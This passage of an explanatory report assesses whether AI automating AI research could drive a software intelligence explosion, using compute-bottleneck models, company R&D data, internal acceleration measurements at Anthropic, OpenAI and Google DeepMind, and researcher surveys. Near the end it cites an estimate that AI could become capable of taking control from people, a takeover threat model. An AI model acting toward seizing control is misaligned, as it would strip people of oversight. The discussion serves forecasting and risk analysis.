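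If σ is in his preferred range, Davidson expects compute to have little effect on the early stages of an explosion. The formula supports this at first. Ten times as much labour makes research 2.8 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 3.2 times as fast if σ is 1. But a thousand times as much labour makes it 10 and 32 times as fast, respectively, so the bottleneck would already matter a great deal to a company with a very large AI workforce. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could make training 100,000 times as efficient in under a year.

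### Where the research compute goes

Companies use most of their research compute for work other than the final training runs of the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts before selling shares.

| Company | R&D compute spending over a year | Share spent on final training runs |
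|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. These shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of most of the training runs. Excluding video models, for example, lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%. The figures also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs.

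The number of experiments OpenAI could run depends heavily on how large an experiment must be to be useful. Its final runs cost about $480 million, so an experiment at 1% of their combined size would cost $4.8 million. The other $4.5 billion would pay for about 940 of these in a year, very few for 20 million artificial researchers. If experiments a million times smaller than the final runs were informative enough, each would cost $480 and the company could afford more than nine million.

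Heavy spending on experiments shows that they are worth their cost to a company with human researchers, but not how much AIs could achieve with fewer experiments. OpenAI has begun to move compute from experiments to running AIs. Cunningham and colleagues quote its statement in July 2026 that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't say how large the share had become, but it must have started at 1% or less.

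### DeepSeek under the chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on whether researchers can substitute for computing power, because they reduced the hardware available to Chinese companies but not their supply of researchers.

DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months while using less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists this among the puzzles of software progress. DeepSeek trained the underlying model, V3, on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the export controls. Denain and Wu note that the H800 has the same peak speed as the leading H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips. DeepSeek's engineers clearly substituted labour for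 hardware when they rewrote low-level code to keep the chips busy despite the slow connections.

DeepSeek said V3's training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. If that run used about a tenth of the company's R&D compute, as at OpenAI, all of that compute cost about $56 million. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. His statement shows that compute was valuable to DeepSeek, but it is weak evidence about σ, because a company short of chips will want more of them even if its researchers can partly make up for the shortage.

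DeepSeek could also learn from companies with far more compute. OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models were worth building, so its competitors didn't have to find that out themselves. Chinese companies have learned from the output of American models too. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude, and that DeepSeek extracted a smaller number. An AI workforce at the leading company would have no more advanced competitor to learn from.

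But companies that borrow ideas still need to run experiments. A company that can copy the leaders should be able to spend more of its compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to confirm or reject it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that borrowed ideas probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute, partly because a company that learns a rival's method may still need about three months to train a new model.

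The controls therefore give some evidence against a σ near zero, since DeepSeek's engineers achieved a lot with inferior chips. This evidence isn't enough to tell whether σ is 0.8 or 2, because the shortage was moderate compared with a 4,000-fold drop in compute per researcher, and there was no otherwise similar company with unrestricted chips to compare DeepSeek with.

### If compute grows more slowly

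A broader test may come if compute growth slows for everyone. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that this would happen soon, because bigger projects take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and the largest data centres take two or three years to build. At around $300 billion, a project may need new chip factories, which take four or five years. Investors also want to see how one generation of AI performs before they pay for a generation ten times as large.

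Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait for it. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer waits would delay this until about 2035. They concede that each tenfold increase might add only four months. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though one to two years is more typical.

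The slowdown had not reached OpenAI by 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, it committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly three times as much as in 2025. But this pace will be hard to keep up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that companies' investment in AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, and that a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes. Longer training times account for about a third of the growth in the size of training runs since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach the longest worthwhile duration, about nine months, by around 2027.

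Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown would matter if compute really is the bottleneck. In their model, an AI's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves only through experiment compute. If both kinds of compute grow at the rate g, then

growth rate of the time horizon = η × (1 + λ/β) × g

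where η measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute. If η, λ and β stay the same, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, reports a horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1. Reaching a horizon of one working month would take about eight more doublings, or 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. If compute had grown half as fast from the start, those doublings would take 9.6 years.

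Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 without the slowdown. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. It is longer because less of the progress toward that harder milestone happens before 2028.

The assumption that η is constant has some support. Whitfill and colleagues compared larger and smaller models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built with nearly the same algorithms. The horizon rose with training compute at about the same rate in both families, though the rise slowed a little among the largest models. If this slowdown is real, the delays would be longer. In a projection that includes it, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

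The forecast dates already look too late, because they extend a trend in which time horizons double about every seven months, and horizons have grown faster than that since 2023. The estimated delays are more useful than the dates, but they depend on the assumption that only experiment compute improves algorithms. That assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%.

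Neither version includes AI researchers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted that AI would do a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, well before a month. In that case, the forecast would be right only if those AIs had to wait for experiments as much as people do.

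## Measurements inside AI companies as research is automated

Since early 2026, the leading AI companies have added AI labour to their research much faster than they could have hired people. If a shortage of research labour has been limiting software progress, that progress should now speed up by more than the companies' extra chips can explain. If experiments are the limit, most of the new labour will be wasted. Data from inside the companies therefore provide the most direct test so far, since earlier evidence came from past decades, small networks and company budgets.

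OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of the company's human researchers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's, research labour would have roughly quadrupled. With a duplication exponent of 0.5, research would then go about twice as fast on the same chips, but it would not speed up at all if experiments were the only limit.

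Nobody knows how valuable an hour of an agent's work is, and OpenAI's supply of chips also grew over this period. A useful test therefore needs to measure how much work AI does, how quickly models improve, and how much of the improvement comes from compute.

### How much of the work AI does

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that people gave only high-level supervision. Anthropic's own models do the rating, so the estimate depends on their judgement.

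It also leaves out work that people lead with a lot of help from AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its products and research systems. A company can therefore use AI heavily even if AI leads only a small share of the work.

OpenAI instead measures how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The rate varies a lot with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI also found that over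 half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September report involved at least one human intervention.

These success rates depend on what researchers choose to delegate. If they give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement. If they keep the hardest tasks for themselves, the success rate across all two-to-four-hour tasks could be much lower than 46%.

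Tests with fixed tasks avoid this problem. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

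Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked its models what they would do next. Another model, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. This shows that the models improved, but not that they have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

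### More code and more output

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to an Infobae report on Anthropic's October securities filing, the figure for the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers are unlikely to have become over five times as productive in three months. Code has probably become so easy to produce that they now write a lot of it for minor purposes.

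A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, gives a reason to expect this. Suppose engineers spend half their time writing code, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build. If writing code took no time, they could spend the whole day on the other work, but their output would only double. An eightfold increase therefore means that each piece of code gets less of the other work, or that AI does some of it.

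Anthropic also surveyed its staff in March 2026, and the median answer among 130 research employees was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

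Even if the fourfold gain were real, Anthropic's research as a whole would not go four times as fast. The company has estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* instead guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. It also cites the AI Futures Project's model, which it understands to require a speedup of about eightfold. If progress rises as some fixed power of the speed of labour, these estimates imply different overall speedups from the reported fourfold gain.

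| Who made the estimate | Labour speed-up that doubles overall progress | Effect of a fourfold labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 40 times | 1.3 times as fast |
| AI Futures Project's model | about 8 times | 1.6 times as fast |
| Redwood Research | about 5 times | 1.8 times as fast |

A 1.3-fold speed-up would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation over a year or two, but a 1.8-fold speed-up should be noticeable in the models.

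### Public measures of capability

METR's time horizon compares AI with people on the same tasks. Understanding AI explains that METR hired programmers and timed them instead of guessing how long the work would take. One task, which took people about eight hours, was to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing code for graphics processors.

According to Anthropic, the time horizon now doubles about every four months, compared with about every seven months in the earlier trend. Such estimates are rough, as the company's own examples show. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 12 hours a year after that. The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. These figures don't show an acceleration, though three models from one company are too few to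 establish a slowdown.

The time-horizon measure is also running out of difficult tasks, so METR could say only that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A further change of pace could therefore be hard to see in time horizons just as research becomes more automated.

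The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on the Rosetta Stone paper's combined scale. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October of that year. These changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. They came too early for AI labour to explain much of them. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and before that Claude wrote only a few percent of the company's code. A better training method can evidently produce the kind of acceleration that people expect from automated research.

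Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which was above the earlier trend, according to Epoch AI. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year before, so the score rose 20 points in a year, about five months more progress than expected. The interval around the older score runs from about 152 to 158, so uncertainty in that score alone means the gain could be anywhere from 16 to 22 points.

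Compute could account for the extra six points. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). With software unchanged, a gain of G points therefore requires e^(G/6.5) times as much compute, or about 2.5 times as much for six points. OpenAI's final training runs used only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, so a developer could make one run 2.5 times larger by moving chips from other work, even if its total supply grew no faster than before.

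### Anthropic's progress since October 2025

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, called the AECI, which includes unreleased models. METR examined it in autumn 2026 with access to internal data. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but found no decisive evidence.

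Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

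The public part of the data also has more than one interpretation. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader redrew METR's graph and suggested that scores had jumped once, when Anthropic moved from Opus to its larger Mythos models, and had then risen about 1.63 times as fast as before. More compute could explain such a jump. If the AECI responds to compute as Epoch AI's index does, a tenfold larger training run adds about 15 points, or a year of progress at the industry's recent pace. But the reader agreed with METR that a jump alone does not fit the data, so something else seems to have sped up as well.

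AI-led research can't have started the acceleration in October 2025, because Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026. The cause might have been AI help with coding, since Claude was already writing a fast-growing share of the code, but it might also have been a larger compute budget or a better training method.

Anthropic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI was close to METR's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's public risk report in August described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. In a private version, the company gave a central estimate slightly under two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic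 that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Progress on other tasks may be slower. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making an algorithm more efficient, from the broad ones that most economic work requires. The narrow ones could accelerate first, because an AI can quickly check whether its changes to an algorithm have worked. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models on the organization's own work tasks. None met its standard for employees, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index.

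### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It reported that its internal capability index had risen steadily and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

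In late November, however, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI that helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

The two statements can both be true. Progress may have stayed steady only because AI supplied the extra effort needed as ideas got harder to find. The gains Kavukcuoglu had in mind may also be more recent than the October data. Still, the October report is better evidence about speed, because it relied on a measured trend and he was speaking in an interview.

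Google DeepMind's steady trend also counts against the idea that automating most coding is enough to speed up progress. The difference from Anthropic may come from how the two companies use AI, or from compute changes that neither has published.

### From finished tasks to faster progress

Automating a quarter of the work doesn't make a company a quarter faster in any simple way. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the research, its part takes no time, and every project needs all kinds of work in fixed proportions. People then have only the rest to do, and research speeds up by a factor of

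1 / (1 − s)

Research goes about 1.35 times as fast when s is 26%, ten times as fast when s is 90%, and a hundred times as fast when s is 99%. On these assumptions, automation has a modest effect for a long time and a very large one near the end, so a small speed-up today is a poor guide to what full automation would bring.

The remaining work may be the hardest to automate. OpenAI analysed the text that its researchers' agents produced between January and August 2026 and found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of it. An agent must also complete every task in a project to finish it unaided. If a project has four tasks and the agent has a 46% chance of completing each one unaided, it does so only about 4% of the time. People therefore have to stay involved in nearly every project, even though agents do almost half of the tasks.

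AI seems to have removed some delays in research. OpenAI reports that several teams held sessions where researchers could get help with failing experiments, and that attendance fell during 2026. One team stopped holding its sessions. Posts on a main internal channel for technical support also declined. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is more closely related to research progress than a count of lines of code is, because researchers used to lose time waiting for help.

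Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. AI may have helped researchers set up experiments faster, or they may have had more chips to run them on, since OpenAI says its compute had also grown a great deal since 2025. The company expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

Training runs add further delay. A run can take three months or more, so a method agents discovered in August could not affect a newly trained model until near the end of the year. Much of the growth in AI use at OpenAI was also recent. OpenAI reports that median use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August, and $2,400 by the November report. Models available in the autumn of 2026 therefore reflect much less AI labour than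 the companies were using by then. Although companies can apply some improvements to existing models sooner, it is too early to treat a steady trend in AI progress as evidence that AI labour has little effect.

### How useful each new model has to be

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Cunningham and colleagues first published in July 2026, estimates how strong the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Three numbers matter:

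- the returns to research effort (r)
- how much a model's capability responds to software efficiency
- how much research effort responds to a more capable model

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three numbers is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the first to 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year. The second is the 6.5 index points from the compute estimate, assuming that better software has the same effect as more compute. The third therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

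They compare this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025. If AI made no difference to productivity at the start and a fourfold difference at the end, the gain per point was

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9%, which is below the threshold. To reach 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise almost 12-fold over those 16 points.

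This comparison is sensitive to its assumptions. The second row of the table uses the higher rate of software progress that Ho gives as his best guess. The last row applies the fourfold gain only to labour and assumes that labour makes up a third of research effort.

| Assumption changed | Gain needed per point | Gain observed per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Software improves tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
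| The true productivity gain is twofold | 15% | 4% |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour | 15% | 3% |

One plausible change would put Anthropic above the threshold, and others would put it far below. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the feedback is probably too weak now but could soon become strong enough.

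The paper also gives a way to estimate the gain from spending. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, then

gain per point = γ × S

where S is the share of the budget that goes on running AI researchers, and γ measures how much one more point is worth compared with running more copies. Older research implies that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so a model one point better is worth about 16% to 35% more copies of the old one. If S is 10%, the gain is only 1.5% to 3% per point. Even with γ at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. Staff reports imply a much larger gain than this method does unless S is already high. Staff may be overestimating the gain, or AI may be worth far more to the companies than they pay for it.

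### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for the figures that would settle most of these disagreements.

| Unknown | Data they ask for |
|---|---|
| How fast software improves | Training compute of models since 2024, and efficiency gains measured at several scales |
| What research effort consists of | Yearly spending on staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, with staff divided by role and seniority |
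| How much a better model helps research | A randomised trial of the productivity gain from extra capability |
| What AI contributes by itself | The share of technical advances that AI produced, and results on real training problems for people, agents and mixed teams |

OpenAI has since published some of these measurements. Its November report covers agent use relative to labour costs and an internal version of the capabilities index. The share of the research budget spent on running AI can't be calculated from the median daily bill at list prices, because OpenAI's own costs are lower and the median doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users use. In August, a tenth of its researchers used more than $7,000 worth a day.

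The randomised trial would measure how more capable models affect the rate of software progress, which a note by two of the paper's co-writers at METR calls the most uncertain link in the chain. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare their progress. If the new model were five points better, it would have to make research about 2.2 times as productive to meet the 15% threshold, and even a small trial might detect a difference that large.

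Such a trial could still mislead if only a few teams had the new model. Those teams could speed up by using chips that slower teams left free, which they could no longer do once every team had the model. The company would also need to record how long each team waited for experiments, or give each team a fixed allowance of compute.

Competition discourages companies from publishing these measurements, as Anthropic's redactions show. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that policymakers consider requiring companies to report standard measures to governments and outside auditors. Existing rules either don't properly cover companies' own use of AI for research or don't specify what companies should report.

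## What AI researchers and forecasters judge

People who work at AI companies have seen data that the companies redact or never publish, so their opinions may reflect information that outsiders can't get. They know what slows down their own work, but they have much less basis for judging what would happen once AI did all of it, because nobody has seen that yet.

### Twenty-five interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

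Of the 25 people interviewed, 20 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but this is weak evidence about the whole field. The interviewers invited 182 people. Seven of those who agreed had written papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight were found through related workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. This method favours researchers who take the subject seriously, even though the interviewers asked for people who might disagree.

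The interviewers first asked how AI would speed up research and whether it might feed back on itself. They then said that some thinkers expect an intelligence explosion, and asked whether the interviewee agreed and which parts seemed doubtful. One of their definitions referred to exponential growth in capabilities and another to explosive growth. These are different outcomes in the growth equation, and neither definition kept hardware fixed.

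Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected gradual change that people could observe as it happened.

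The interviewees explained the split in different ways. A former company scientist said that insiders had seen earlier objections to rapid progress turn out false. Others pointed out that believers tend to join the companies, and that companies have to impress investors. Academics face the opposite pressure, and one PhD student said that anyone who raises the subject risks being thought a crackpot. The interviews can't show how much of the disagreement comes from better information and how much from these pressures.

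### Compute, data and judgement

Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. These are counts of transcripts that mention each topic, so the other 14 interviewees did not necessarily think compute was plentiful. Some of the 11 also saw compute as an engineering problem that more investment would solve. One of the researchers coded the transcripts by theme alone, and another reader might have counted differently.

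In 15 interviews, people distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the former to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficulty was recognising good ideas, since AI can already produce plenty of ideas. If the only way to tell whether an idea is good is to train a model with it, then compute limits how many ideas can be judged.

In ten interviews, participants also cited limited compute as a reason for companies to keep their best research models to themselves. A former company scientist suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. At that rate, a company would have a strong reason to divert chips from its customers, and it could quickly switch its inference compute to running research models.

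Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, an earlier study, asked five researchers to imagine that AI had already automated AI research. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. The difference in emphasis is to be expected, because the scenario assumes there is no longer a shortage of research labour. A software intelligence explosion would have to happen under the same condition, so this answer is more relevant to it than complaints about today's bottlenecks.

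### Half the researchers or half the hardware progress

AI Impacts has asked much larger groups how past progress would have changed with less of one input. In one question, respondents considered a past decade with half as much researcher effort in AI, for example from 500 researchers instead of 1,000. In another, they considered the cost of computing hardware falling by a factor of five instead of 20. The table gives the median estimated loss of progress from the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

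| Change to the past decade | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Hardware costs fall fivefold, not 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half the work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

Between 59 and 71 people answered each question in 2016. The 2022 survey had 738 responses in total, though each person saw only some of the questions. Both surveys took place before ChatGPT was released, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

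A third round in October 2023 had 2,778 responses, 15% of the people contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents again thought slower hardware progress would have reduced AI progress the most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it the least.

These answers seem to favour Moravec's view that hardware sets the pace, but the questions about hardware and researchers are not equivalent. The hardware question describes a decade with about half as much hardware growth, on a logarithmic scale. The researcher question describes a field with half as many people in every year but the same rate of growth. If the field actually grew tenfold, the equivalent question would have described one that grew only about threefold. Respondents might have expected that to harm progress much more.

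The researchers' median also doesn't give a clear value for the duplication exponent, λ. If halving effort cuts all progress by 25%, then 0.5^λ = 0.75 and λ is about 0.4. But if half of progress comes from hardware and would have continued anyway, the whole loss falls on software, which then progresses half as fast, and λ is 1.

The answers about hardware and algorithms are hard to reconcile. If the two contributed separately, halving the growth of each would remove half of its share of progress, and the two losses would total at most about 50%. The 2022 medians total 110%. Researchers may believe that hardware and algorithms each contribute little without the other, which would fit the evidence on scale-dependent improvements. They may also have answered intuitively. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the questions, because answers of 0% and 100% were surprisingly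 common.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an older survey, asked about the opposite case, unlimited compute. Of the participants, 51.2% thought it would at least double the rate of progress, while the rest expected less than a doubling or gave some other answer. These responses are closer to Sandberg's view than the answers to AI Impacts are.

### How likely is explosive progress?

AI Impacts also described the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could cause an intelligence explosion, making technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the latest answers on whether this argument is broadly correct.

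| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| 21–40% | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| 41–60% | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| 61–80% | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| 81–100% | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Number of answers | 232 | 386 | 299 |

The median answer was "about even chance" every time, but only about a quarter of respondents chose it. The rest were spread widely on both sides, so the median gives a misleading impression of agreement.

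In a separate question, respondents assumed that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then estimated how likely global technological progress was to speed up dramatically as a result, for example tenfold. In all three rounds, the median estimate was 20% for the first two years and 80% for the first 30. In 2023, 298 people answered.

The 20% is not an estimate of the chance of a software intelligence explosion. AI that could automate AI research would probably arrive before AI that was better and cheaper at everything, including physical work, so a software explosion could be over before the two years begin. The question also covers all technology and does not hold the supply of hardware fixed.

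These surveys roughly indicate whether researchers link the date of advanced AI to how fast AI progresses afterwards. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined forecast for AI that outperforms people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. On the overhang argument alone, an earlier date should make an abrupt change less likely, but the two-year median stayed at 20%. Perhaps few respondents had the argument in mind, or the progress that brought the date forward also made them expect faster change afterwards. The median may also not show a small shift, because respondents tend to answer in round numbers.

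The wording of the question could matter as much as any of this. Grace and colleagues got a forecast of 2047 when they asked about automating all tasks, and 2116 when they asked about automating all occupations. If such similar questions can get answers 69 years apart, describing an intelligence explosion differently could easily change the 20% figure.

### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that AI had been in an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thought it was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He said there were now "more companies than ideas", and he thought a hundred times more compute would make a difference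 but would not transform everything.

Sutskever said that compute was the limit in the 1990s, when researchers had good ideas but computers too small to prove them. He thinks this has changed because testing an idea takes far less compute than building the best possible system. AlexNet needed two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he compared to about two of today's.

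Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with more and more compute. Without such tests, a company with 50 ideas may not be able to tell which one is the next transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history but thought that a genuinely different approach would not need the largest possible test. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly support him, since fairly small runs revealed the transformer's growing advantage. However, Sutskever's examples are all successes, so they leave out the compute that researchers spent on ideas that failed.

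Sutskever also has a commercial interest in arguing that ideas matter more than compute, because his company has less compute than its rivals. Companies with more compute have an interest in arguing the opposite. Sutskever's company had raised $3 billion, while Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that his competitors divide their compute among many projects and products.

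An employee of a large industry laboratory gave nearly the opposite account eight years earlier, in *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017). This person thought that progress was almost entirely limited by hardware and data, and that researchers in the mid-1950s would have reached the methods of 2017 within ten to twenty years if they had been given that year's hardware and data. Both accounts may be right about their own time, since the compute available to researchers grew enormously in between.

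If Sutskever is right that companies are buying chips faster than anyone is finding ideas to use them well, the conditions are in place for the late and abrupt arrival of AI that Sandberg describes. Sutskever, however, expects a less sudden arrival. He imagines the first superintelligence as a very able student who still has to learn each job, and he would release it gradually. He also mentions that human neurons may compute more than people think, in which case a method that learns like a person might need much more hardware.

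### An even chance, and a sceptic's reply

Greenblatt has put the chance that a "software-only singularity" is feasible at roughly 50%, meaning that software progress could get more than about five years ahead of its trend without AI first having to expand the supply of chips. He gave 75% to the weaker claim that AI could become capable of taking control from people before massively expanding chip production. The 75% figure assumes AI surpasses top human experts before 2040.

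He estimated that each year algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold, compute grows fourfold, and research labour grows 1.6-fold after allowing for duplicated effort. To separate the effects of compute and labour, he used guesses and some poll answers about how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of their compute. He settled on a 2.5-fold slowdown, which gives compute a weight of log₁₀(2.5), or about 0.4, and labour a weight of 0.6.

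Greenblatt's first calculation contained a mistake, which he acknowledged after another participant in the discussion reworked it. On fixed hardware, the corrected return to research labour is

0.6 × ln(3.5) / (0.4 × ln(4) + 0.6 × ln(1.6)) ≈ 0.90

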